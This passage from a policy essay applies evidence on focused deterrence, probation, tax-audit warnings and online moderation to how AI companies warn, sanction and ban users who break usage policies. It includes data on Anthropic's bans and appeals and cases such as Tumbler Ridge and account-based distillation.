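These figures pool all five markets. When the markets were analyzed separately, only 2 of the 20 first-year results were statistically significant, although 16 pointed towards less crime. The effects were largest in the first and last markets, and small or absent in the other three.

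The West End result depends heavily on the comparison area. Calls to police there fell from 1,788 to 1,609 in the year after the meeting, a drop of 10%. In the comparison area, they rose from 1,788 to 2,682. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the assumption that the West End would have got much worse without the programme.

The comparison blocks resembled the West End and were in the same city, so some of its dealers may have moved there. If they did, the added crime in those blocks would have made the intervention look more effective than it was. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this, so they checked whether crime rose in the remaining drug markets after each intervention. After the West End meeting, drug crime in one of those markets, Southside, reached about 2.4 times the level predicted from its own comparison area. That was one of two significant increases in 40 tests,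 about as many as chance alone would produce.

Closing a market also doesn't mean people buy fewer drugs. Reuter and Pollack (2012), in *Good markets make bad neighbors*, think most of the West End's customers found sellers in places that caused less disruption or were harder for police to reach. That still counts as a success for the programme, whose purpose was to free the neighbourhood from the market.

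### Attempts in other cities

The US Department of Justice began paying for other cities to learn the method. Saunders, Robbins and Ober (2017), in *Moving From Efficacy to Effectiveness*, followed seven places that received the training. Three failed to carry out the programme. Four held at least one meeting with dealers, but only the site that had followed the High Point model most closely reduced crime, by 28% overall and 56% for drug crime. The average reduction in overall crime was 16% among places that carried out the programme and 4% among all seven.

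An enforcer deciding whether to adopt the method should give more weight to the 4%, because it can't know beforehand whether its own attempt will stall. The three researchers similarly criticise the rush to spread a programme widely after one success, before anyone knows whether it works elsewhere.

Some sites also took on a harder task than High Point had. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood* summary, the target area in Flint, Michigan, was more than one square mile, about four times the size of the West End. Detectives would have found it much harder to list every dealer in an area that large.

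Researchers disagree about which sites carried out the programme well, which makes it hard to blame every failure on poor execution. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), a research centre at George Mason University, judged that Roanoke, Virginia, followed the original programme faithfully in every phase. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) instead lists Roanoke among the places where residents' distrust of the police undermined the programme. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood* summary for Roanoke, total crime fell 23% in one neighbourhood, with no significant change in violent or drug crime, and only violent crime fell in another.

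Some attempts started well but did not last. Police in Winston-Salem, near High Point, came to focus on whether the dealers they had warned were finding work and staying out of trouble. Drug dealing gradually returned to the neighbourhood, and Kennedy and Wong report that the department planned to repeat the whole operation.

### The Campbell review

In a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Braga and colleagues found 24 evaluations of focused deterrence, 23 from the United States and one from Scotland. None assigned people or places at random. Nineteen reported a significant fall in at least one kind of crime.

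The review converts each result to an effect size, the difference between the treated and comparison groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Evaluations | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.383 |
| 12 programmes aimed at gangs and other violent groups | 0.657 |
| 3 programmes aimed at high-risk individuals | 0.204 |
| 9 programmes aimed at drug markets | 0.091 |
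| Designs with closely matched comparison groups | 0.194 |
| Designs with weaker comparison groups | 0.703 |

Drug-market programmes had the smallest effect, partly because four of the nine had trouble carrying out the plan. The other five had an average effect of 0.184, which is still small. Estimated effects also differ widely between strong and weak study designs. An early study that compared Boston with other cities credited its programme against gang violence with a 63% fall in youth homicides. A study of a later version compared targeted gangs with similar ones in Boston and found a 31% fall in shootings. The stricter study found a smaller effect, though the two measured different crimes in different decades.

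Studies that find no effect are also less likely to reach a journal. Braga and colleagues estimated how many such studies might be missing, and adding them lowered the average effect from 0.383 to 0.215. Braga had helped to evaluate four of the programmes, including both of Boston's.

The review found no significant displacement of crime, but only five of the 24 evaluations looked for it. Some found that crime also fell outside the targeted groups or areas. In Boston, untargeted gangs that were rivals or allies of the targeted ones had 24% fewer shootings than similar gangs elsewhere in the city.

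Braga and colleagues stopped searching for studies in October 2015. They mention one later randomised trial, in which people on probation or parole who attended a warning meeting were less likely to be arrested over the next 17 months. Those who chose to attend may already have been more willing to change, and the trial's title refers to "self-selection bias".

### HOPE and swift jail terms

Courts have also tested fast and certain punishment on probationers, offenders they allow to stay in the community under supervision. Kleiman argued that many offenders are impulsive and poorly informed, so severe sentences that come rarely and late do little to deter them. On ordinary probation, an officer might overlook many failed drug tests and missed appointments, then ask a judge to send the person to prison for years.

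Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) in 2004. At an opening hearing, he told probationers that every violation would have consequences. They took random drug tests, and anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment soon went to jail, usually for a few days.

Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported in 2009 that, in a randomised trial, people on HOPE failed fewer drug tests, missed fewer appointments and had fewer new arrests than people on ordinary probation. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then ran a larger randomised trial at four sites on the US mainland, and reported in 2016 that the HOPE approach had not reduced new arrests overall.

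Defenders of HOPE, including Alm, argued that the four sites had copied its rules without its other strengths, such as a committed judge and well-trained probation officers who helped people change. But Lattimore and colleagues judged that the sites had largely followed the model. If HOPE does need an exceptional judge, that limits how widely courts can use it. Ordinary probation may also have been better at the four sites than in Honolulu, leaving less to improve.

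For an AI company, the closest equivalent is a short suspension after every detected violation. Software could act faster than a court, but the trials' conflicting results are a reason to test the suspensions on a random group of users first.

### What carries over to AI enforcement

Parts of the High Point method work just as well online. A company can choose one kind of violation, list the accounts responsible, and collect the evidence before it contacts anyone. It can then keep those cases ready to use, as the police did.

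The company can also copy the test purchases. If it wants to stop people from reselling access to its models, its staff can pose as customers before and after the campaign and count how many sellers will supply them. This shows whether new customers can still buy access, even if sellers have learned to avoid the company's classifiers.

Much of what made High Point work has no online equivalent, though. A drug market had a location that both buyers and sellers knew. Once the sellers left, buyers stopped driving through, so a new seller would have found few customers. Someone who uses a model to write fake reviews needs no meeting place, so there is no market to close. The analogy fits better when violators sell each other things like account access or instructions for getting around safeguards.

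The police also knew who the dealers were and where they lived. A drug charge still applies when a person moves to another neighbourhood, but a ban does little to deter someone who can easily replace the account.

The evaluations can't show which part of focused deterrence reduces crime, and Braga and colleagues call most of them "black box" studies. In High Point, most of the drop in crime may have come from the threat of arrest or from the involvement of families and neighbours. An AI company usually can't call in a user's family, and if it copies only the threat, it could be leaving out the part that mattered most.

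Coordination should be easier for an AI company than for a city. High Point needed police, prosecutors, social services and residents to work together, and several other cities could not manage it. An AI company holds the evidence and controls the sanction itself. Its sales staff may resist a case against a valuable customer, but the company can settle that internally. It can also offer practical help, such as a permitted way to do the same work.

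A company must also decide whether driving a trade out of sight is good enough. If resellers move from public websites to private chat groups, casual users may give up looking, which protects the company's revenue and keeps some people from breaking the rule. This would do little to stop fraud, because committed fraudsters will find the private groups.

### Violators who resemble a drug market

Companies that build similar products on the same model are a much closer match than anonymous users. Suppose an AI company learns that 25 firms selling tenant-screening software let its model reject housing applicants without the required human review. These firms have names, contracts and reputations, and would need time to rebuild their products on another model. The AI company could cut off the two or three causing the most harm, prepare cases against the rest, and help them add the missing review.

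The firms' trade association and the landlords who buy the software could take on some of the role that families and neighbours played in High Point. A firm would find their questions hard to ignore, especially if the landlords could be liable for unlawful rejections. The company should act against all 25 firms at once, because any firm it missed could avoid the cost of review and undercut the others.

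A list of firms breaking the policy would be harder to compile than High Point's list of dealers. Officers could confirm a suspicion by buying drugs from the dealer, but the AI company would need each firm's records to confirm a violation. It would also have to start with firms whose use of its model it can recognise.

Unauthorised resellers are a less exact match, although they have a visible meeting place on GitHub. A small group may account for much of the activity, as with the 16 dealers in the West End, since ten projects drew most of the interest that Hou and colleagues recorded on GitHub. People who run popular projects often know one another's work, so action against the ten could make others cautious, as enforcement seems to have done among Boston's connected gangs.

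But anyone who has downloaded a project can publish a copy under a new name within minutes, and the copy's owner may live in a country where the AI company has no practical legal remedy. The company would have to keep searching for copies long after the first campaign. High Point's police did the same on a smaller scale, sending informants back to closed markets once a month to try to buy drugs.

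Routers and gateways may be the best candidates. OpenAI should know who they are, because they now need its approval. If a firm's business depends on that approval, it can't make up for losing it by signing up with a new email address.

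## Warning violators before punishing them

Police in High Point and tax officials in Lima both warned people before punishing them, and some complied before the enforcer took further action. Warnings suit an enforcer with little capacity because automated messages cost almost nothing and can reach every suspected violator at once. Some people also don't know the rule or think nobody is watching, and a warning can correct them.

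Telling violators their true risk of punishment deters them only if that risk is high enough. In the earlier example, a ban deters only users who think their monthly risk of being banned is above 5%, so telling violators that the true average is 1% would not stop them. A personal warning is more useful because the user learns that the company has noticed their account, but it still works only if the user believes the company will act.

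### Audit threats in Minnesota and Denmark

Tax offices are a good place to test warnings because they can send letters to randomly chosen people and then see what those people report. In January 1995, Minnesota's Department of Revenue told 1,724 taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared them with similar people who got no letter. Among those with incomes of up to $100,000, the letter raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, or about 6% each. After Coleman adjusted for the extra business owners and low earners in the sample, the tax gain was $41, which could be due to chance, though it was $51 on a more sensitive measure.

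The letter worked best on people who could most easily hide income. Farmers and business owners who paid estimated tax during the year paid $186 more, compared with $36 for others in the same income range.

Wealthy taxpayers responded differently. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, report that their declared income "fell sharply" relative to the comparison group. They suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to start from a low figure. The fall is uncertain, however. Coleman found no clear difference in averages because high incomes vary so much from year to year, but a test less sensitive to extreme cases showed a modest drop. A large deployer with lawyers might respond to an AI company's warning in the same way, by conceding as little as possible.

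Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested threats of different strengths in Denmark. In 2008, the tax office sent letters telling one random group of employees that it would certainly audit them and another that it would audit half the group. A third group got no letter. The letters arrived shortly after people received tax returns that the office had already filled in with information from employers and banks. Without a letter, 13.4% of people changed their return. The letters raised this by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through changes that increased the tax due.

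The threat of a certain audit had about twice the effect of the threat of a 50% chance of one. With capacity for 1,000 audits, the office could therefore have threatened 1,000 people with a certain audit or 2,000 people with a 50% chance, and prompted about the same number of corrections. The experiment did not test a threat as weak as a 1% chance.

The office had also audited a random half of the sample the year before, without announcing it. Auditors found evasion equal to 37% of the income people reported themselves, but only 0.3% of the income employers and other third parties reported for them. The next year, those audited declared about 2,550 kroner ($490) more than the rest, and 91% of the increase was self-reported income. The audits had no clear effect on income reported by third parties, which people already had little chance of hiding.

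This suggests that an AI company's warnings could have the most effect when the company relies on a deployer's own reports, for example about whether a loan officer checked the loan refusals Claude drafted. A threat of closer checks adds little if a classifier already reliably catches and blocks the request.

### Threats, reminders and moral appeals

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined the results of 53 papers on randomised trials of tax messages. On average, only about a quarter of people who received no message complied, partly because many trials involved people who had already missed a deadline.

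| Message from the tax office | Average share who complied |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Reminder | 27.7% |
| Reminder with a moral appeal or other non-threatening message | 29.1% |
| Reminder with a warning about audits or penalties | 30.9% |

Threats worked best, but they raised compliance by only 5.9 percentage points, which is about 8% of the 75% who would otherwise not have complied. If a warning had the same effect on 100,000 violators of a usage policy, about 92,000 would remain, far above the tipping point of 20,000.

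The true effects are probably smaller than reported, since Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers favour positive and statistically significant results. The gains also seemed to shrink by about 1.4 percentage points after two months. In-person visits worked better than letters by about 2.6 percentage points, so a call to a large deployer may be worth an investigator's time.

Minnesota also tried moral appeals, sending two different letters to about 20,000 people each. One explained what taxes pay for and had no clear effect. The department used the other to tell people that most taxpayers pay what they owe, and Coleman found a modest gain. But Kleven and colleagues cite a later analysis of the experiment by Blumenthal's team, which found that moral appeals had no effect. A company facing widespread violations might not be able to tell users honestly that most of them comply.

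### Warnings on Twitter and Facebook

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested warnings on Twitter in the summer of 2020. They identified accounts that Twitter might suspend for hate speech and saved their follower lists. After Twitter suspended some of the accounts, the researchers found 4,327 followers who also regularly used hateful words. They sent most of these followers a public tweet that named the suspended account and warned that they could be suspended too. The rest, chosen at random, received no warning.

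Before the warnings, hateful tweets made up about 7% of the warned users' posts. The warnings cut that share by 0.7 percentage points, or 10%, over the following week. Politer messages, in which the sender acknowledged the user's right to self-expression, cut it by 15% to 20%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The differences between wordings were small enough to be due to chance, and the effect had faded a month later.

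The researchers sent these warnings from accounts with about 100 followers and no power to suspend anyone. People might take an official warning more seriously, or it might anger them more. The tweets may also have worked by making people think about their language, without frightening them. Yildirim and colleagues describe a test in which Twitter itself asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it, and 34% either reviewed the reply or decided not to send it. An AI company could similarly show a notice before the model answers, while the user can still change the request.

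On Facebook, the warning came with an immediate penalty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million comments from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above a certain score. Above a higher score, it deleted them and warned the commenters. Comments just above and just below the deletion score are nearly identical, so comparing the commenters shows the effect of deletion.

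First-time offenders just below the line had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next seven days. Deletion with a warning reduced this by 0.12, or about half. The benefit remained after 28 days, although by then people were commenting about as much as before. Hiding comments had no clear effect. The researchers could not separate the warning's effect from the deletion's, and their results apply only to comments near the line. Still, the results suggest that an AI company should block the offending reply and explain why at the same time.

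### France's warnings to music and film pirates

Under a 2009 law, France ran a national warning programme that became known as "graduated response". An agency called HADOPI emailed internet subscribers whose connections had been used to share pirated music or films. If the sharing continued, it sent a registered letter, and it could eventually refer the case to a prosecutor.

Researchers disagree about whether France's HADOPI anti-piracy law worked. Brett Danaher and colleagues compared music sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in other European countries, and attributed an increase in French sales to the law. Michael Arnold and colleagues surveyed French internet users and found that the law had not deterred piracy. Some people who understood the law well had moved to sources that HADOPI didn't monitor.

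Neither method is conclusive, because French sales could have risen for reasons that didn't apply in the other countries, and people may not answer honestly about piracy. But the survey suggests that warnings, like the checkpoints in Rajasthan, can push violators towards routes that nobody is watching.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI send

Anthropic warns users when it believes that their prompts violate its usage policy. For API customers, warnings depend on whether violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, so a deployer may be warned because of a few of its own customers, much as a French internet subscriber could be warned because of a teenager in the house. Anyone who thinks a warning is mistaken can email the company.

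OpenAI says its warnings inform users about potential violations and consequences. It considers the severity of a violation and the user's past violations when deciding what action to take. It says it may give the details and reasons, but does not commit to doing so. The GPT-5 warnings it emails to developers are more specific because they include a deadline.

### What a notice should contain

A useful notice states the rule, the conduct at issue, the required change, the deadline, the consequence of not complying and how to object. The example below is an invented notice to the marketing agency described earlier, which generates 40,000 fake reviews a month.

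| Part of the notice | Too vague | Clear enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "You have breached our policies." | "Our usage policy forbids fake product reviews." |
| Conduct | "We detected unusual activity." | "In June, your account generated about 40,000 reviews by invented customers. Three examples are attached." |
| Change required | "Please use our service responsibly." | "Stop generating these reviews. You may still use the model to summarise real ones." |
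| Deadline | "Act promptly." | "You have until 31 July." |
| Consequence | "We may take further action." | "If the reviews continue after that date, we will close your account." |
| Way to object | "Contact support." | "If we are wrong, reply by 15 July. A member of staff will answer before we take any action." |

If a deployer attaches safety identifiers to its requests, the notice should also list the identifiers involved in the violations, so the deployer knows which customers to stop.

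Offering help does not replace imposing a consequence. Minnesota offered 3,448 taxpayers a telephone line for tax questions, but the offer had no net effect on the income they reported or the tax they paid. Only about 14% called, slightly below the usual rate. A help line might do more for a deployer that has just received a deadline and doesn't know how to meet it.

### How warnings fail

The most damaging mistake is to threaten more people than the company can punish. Suppose it sends a final warning to all 100,000 violators but can ban only 1,000 a month. If they all ignore it, about 94% will still have their accounts after six months, and they will have little reason to believe the next warning. *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, by Kasper and Alm, reports a similar problem in a laboratory experiment. Audits that uncovered undeclared income made people more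 compliant afterwards, while ineffective audits made them less so.

The company should limit threats with a set date to the number it can carry out and send everyone else a general notice, as the Lima researchers suggest. A small deployer that gets a vague threat may also give up a permitted use because it can't tell what the company objects to, while a less careful deployer carries on.

A detailed notice can help evaders, because someone who learns exactly which words or what volume triggered the classifier can stay just below the limit. A reseller can also use the time before the deadline to move customers to new accounts. The company can avoid most of this by quoting only the user's own requests, which the user already knows, and keeping its detection methods and thresholds private. If an account costs $2 to replace, a warning mostly gives the violator time to prepare, so the company may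 do better closing all the linked accounts at once. It should also skip the warning for confirmed cases of extreme harm.

Warnings also alarm people who have done nothing wrong. Minnesota's letters led to a newspaper story headlined "Many upset over letter hinting audit". In Denmark, some people complained about being chosen, and Kleven and colleagues presumed these complainers were honest, since tax cheats would not want attention. Antinyan and Asatryan know of no tax study that measured such burdens on recipients, though they think the burdens could be substantial.

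Warnings from an AI company could cause more alarm than warnings from a tax office because the company's suspicions are often wrong. If it warned every flagged account in the earlier classifier example, just over half of the warnings would go to innocent users. Some of them would appeal, which takes up reviewers' time, and others might stop doing legitimate work. In the tax trials, a plain reminder achieved nearly half the gain of a threat. The company could therefore send a reminder of the rule, without an accusation, to accounts that only a classifier has flagged, and reserve threats for accounts that a person has checked.

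## Sanctions, repeat accounts and appeals

A warning deters people only if something happens to those who ignore it. An AI company can ban them, but it also has several milder options. An older version of Anthropic's usage policy let the company "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. A later version also lets it warn or limit violators, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

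A company could arrange its options as a ladder and check more carefully before the steps where a mistake would do more damage:

| Step | What the violator loses | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | One answer | None beyond the classifier |
| Slow the account | The ability to produce in bulk | Automatic, with an end date |
| Remove one feature | One way of using the service | A person looks at a few examples |
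| Suspend the account | All use for a set time | A person reads the flagged conversations |
| Ban the account | The account and its history | A person reads them in context and hears business customers first |
| Ban linked accounts | Every account traced to the same person | A person confirms the link, since families and offices share devices and cards |
| Report to the police | Possibly their liberty | Specialists assess the danger |

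Blocking a forbidden reply takes away what the violator wanted without punishing anyone. In the earlier example, 100,000 users each gain $10 a month from breaking a rule, and the tipping point is 20,000 violators. If a classifier blocked 90% of the forbidden replies, the gain would fall to about $1 and the tipping point would rise to 200,000. Breaking the rule would then no longer be worthwhile, even if all 100,000 users did it. Blocking helps less if people can get the same answer by rewording the request.

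Slowing an account hurts people who need volume, such as mass producers of fake reviews, and barely affects an ordinary user flagged by mistake.

### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's pyramid comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with Ian Ayres. The regulator escalates only when milder responses fail. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there, with persuasion. Warnings and fines come next, and at the top the regulator takes away a firm's licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

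Each step leaves fewer cases for the next. Suppose blocked replies persuade 70,000 of 100,000 violators to stop. Slowing the other 30,000 accounts stops half of them, and a week's suspension stops 12,000 of the remaining 15,000. That leaves investigators with 3,000 cases, or three months' work at 1,000 a month. Staff would need far longer to read the conversations before all 15,000 suspensions, so the company would have to automate most short suspensions and let people appeal.

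As with warnings, the company should skip the lower steps for organised groups, for extreme harms such as a credible plan to kill someone, and for people who have kept breaking the rules after milder sanctions. A banned user who returns should start at the step their old account had reached. Otherwise, they could get another round of warnings by signing up with a new email address.

A company may also escalate sanctions too slowly when the violator is a good customer. In its filing to go public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), though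 some of it probably came from permitted use. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to hesitate.

### When to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the usage policy, but they did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained to Canada's AI minister that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the teenager carried out a mass shooting in which eight people died.

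About a dozen OpenAI employees had looked at the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to press reports summarised in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI then discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting repeat violators had missed.

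The ban ended the user's access to a chatbot but did not reduce the danger to other people, and OpenAI could no longer watch that account for signs of a plan. When someone may be about to hurt others, a company therefore has to decide whether to contact the police separately from whether to ban the account.

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, method or time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI had begun this work several months before the letter, so probably before the attack. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning violators, and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

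OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria have produced more referrals or better ones. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said whether it will include those numbers.

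In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after the company passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the charge and says that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. A company that makes a referral should supply both sides, because the model's reply can change the meaning of what the user writes next.

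Referring more people to the police also means referring more innocent ones. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A process that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly referred one innocent user in 100,000 would produce about 5,000 mistaken referrals, so fewer than 2% of all referrals would be correct. OpenAI has warned that referring users too often could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced.

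Reports of child sexual abuse material require much less guesswork, and companies make far more of them. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads with known images.

The courts may push companies to refer more cases of violence to the police. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it should have warned the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026) and is contesting a privacy regulator's order for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

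### Banned users who come back

A ban deters only as much as a new account costs, and cheap accounts also lower the tipping point. Whether a banned user returns depends on what the new account is worth before the company closes it. If the user gains g a day, the account lasts d days, and opening it costs c, returning pays when:

g × d > c

Suppose someone selling fake reviews makes $30 a day, pays $50 for each new account and keeps it for ten days. Each account brings in $300. The company could raise the cost of an account above $300, but that would also keep out many honest people. If it found each new account within a day instead, the seller would earn $30 from a $50 account, a loss of $20.

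Companies are also trying to make repeat accounts harder to open. By April 2026, Anthropic was asking some users to prove their identity, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). In November, OpenAI reportedly began limiting how many paid accounts people can open with one device or payment card.

These measures can be enough to deter an opportunist, such as a student who wants a forbidden essay or a shop owner who tries a few fake reviews. Such people gain little and may give up at a small obstacle. Organised groups have budgets and staff, and treat closed accounts as a routine expense. The company should aim to keep these groups out and to limit what they get before it finds them.

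Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest published example. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

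The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked ordinary on their own. One reselling service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new ones replaced those Anthropic banned. A $50 identity check on each account would have cost that service $1 million, which a well-funded customer might pay. Finding 20,000 people to pass the check would be harder.

Anthropic, which published the accusation, competes with the three companies. But it says partners saw the same groups on their own platforms. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of similar copying, and Google reported stopping a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

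Closing fraudulent accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts and tightened checks on the education, research and start-up programmes that these accounts most often exploited. It also shares what it learns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

If a company finds a group's whole network of accounts before closing any of them, the group has less chance to rebuild, but the violations continue in the meantime. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that a group can extract a lot during a delay of even a few days. A company can wait longer when the harm is commercial than when people are in danger.

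Sharing information matters because organised groups rarely depend on one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes bans on two groups of accounts that the company believes were run from China, where it doesn't offer ChatGPT. One of the groups had shared images with an operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025. OpenAI didn't think this was enough to prove a connection, so even a company with full access to its own logs may not know whether a violator has returned.

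An AI company must also check who controls an account before punishing its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling the key would stop the criminals, but the customer is a victim and needs a new key rather than a ban.

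### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published the number of bans and appeals every six months since the second half of 2024. The last two columns are ratios of its rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
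| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Anthropic gives no reason for the almost eightfold rise in bans in 2026. It tied its figures for early 2025 to its usage policy alone, and from the next period it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. This broader description can't explain the rise, because the change came one period before it.

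The networks copying Claude can't explain the rise either, unless there were many more of them, because 24,000 accounts are about 0.2% of the total. User growth probably explains part of it, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Automated sign-ups could explain much of the rest, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown.

People appealed only about 3.5% of the bans, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because the appealed bans may differ from the rest. People wrongly banned from paid accounts have a strong reason to appeal, which would make the rate too high as an estimate, while those wrongly banned from free accounts may just leave or open another, which would make it too low. Guilty users may also appeal, and reviewers can wrongly grant or reject appeals.

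Anthropic's wrongful bans over the six months could therefore number anywhere from 42,000, if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, to about 1.2 million, if the people who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those who did.

A company can narrow this range by having staff review a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. Reviewing 2,000 bans at ten minutes each would take about 330 hours. If 5% of all bans were wrong, the sample's estimate would usually be within one percentage point of that. The rise in successful appeals is still a warning sign, because reviewers are finding more mistakes among the appealed cases.

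### Wrongful and disputed bans

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows what can happen when software decides both bans and appeals. In March 2026, it said it would give AI a larger role in both, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review.

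Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts reporters asked about. Even if both claims are true, Meta could wrongly ban as many people as before, because making 15% more decisions would cancel out a 13% lower error rate. An appeal also adds little if a similar system reviews the same evidence, because it is likely to repeat the mistake.

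An accusation can harm a user as much as the ban itself. Hackers took over the accounts of the founder of a Juneteenth organisation, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She got them back only after The New York Times intervened.

In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts, often without sending an email. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that most complaints seemed to come from people who had resold access, shared accounts or bought subscriptions at prices meant for poorer countries. Others said they had only ever used their accounts themselves. The outlet found no public statement from OpenAI on 8 November, the day the complaints spread, so its explanations were guesses. If OpenAI closed the accounts to enforce a rule, its silence wasted much of the deterrent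 effect, because users who don't know why they lost an account can't tell what to stop doing.

The outlet also reported that OpenAI had earlier suspended a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher took software apart to study it. OpenAI apologised and restored the account 11 days later, saying it had never prohibited such work.

Google's case that month concerned how far a ban should reach. A developer lost his whole Google account while trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, and his complaint drew millions of views. Google restored the account within a day. It said that its protections against account hijacking had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension was unrelated to AI use. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google's policy is normally to warn people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity,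 then disable only that service.

That limit makes sense even for a company that wants strong deterrence. Losing email, photos and payments along with a chatbot would frighten people more, but each mistaken ban would do far more damage. Some developers responded to the case by recommending throwaway accounts for trying Google's AI models. If many people did this, Google would find it harder to recognise returning violators, and a ban would have almost no effect on the person behind the account.

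### Who gets a human reviewer

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 66,000 hours, or more than 70 people working full time for the half-year. A company that can't hire that many has to decide which appeals a person reads first. Answering in order of arrival would be simple, but could leave a business that had lost its main tool waiting behind thousands of people who had opened their accounts that morning.

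A better order compares the harm a reviewer is likely to prevent with the time it takes:

priority = (chance the ban is wrong × loss if it is wrong) / minutes of review

The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart appeals can be.

| Appeal from | Chance the ban is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Minutes of review | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free account opened that day | 2% | $5 | 5 | $0.02 |
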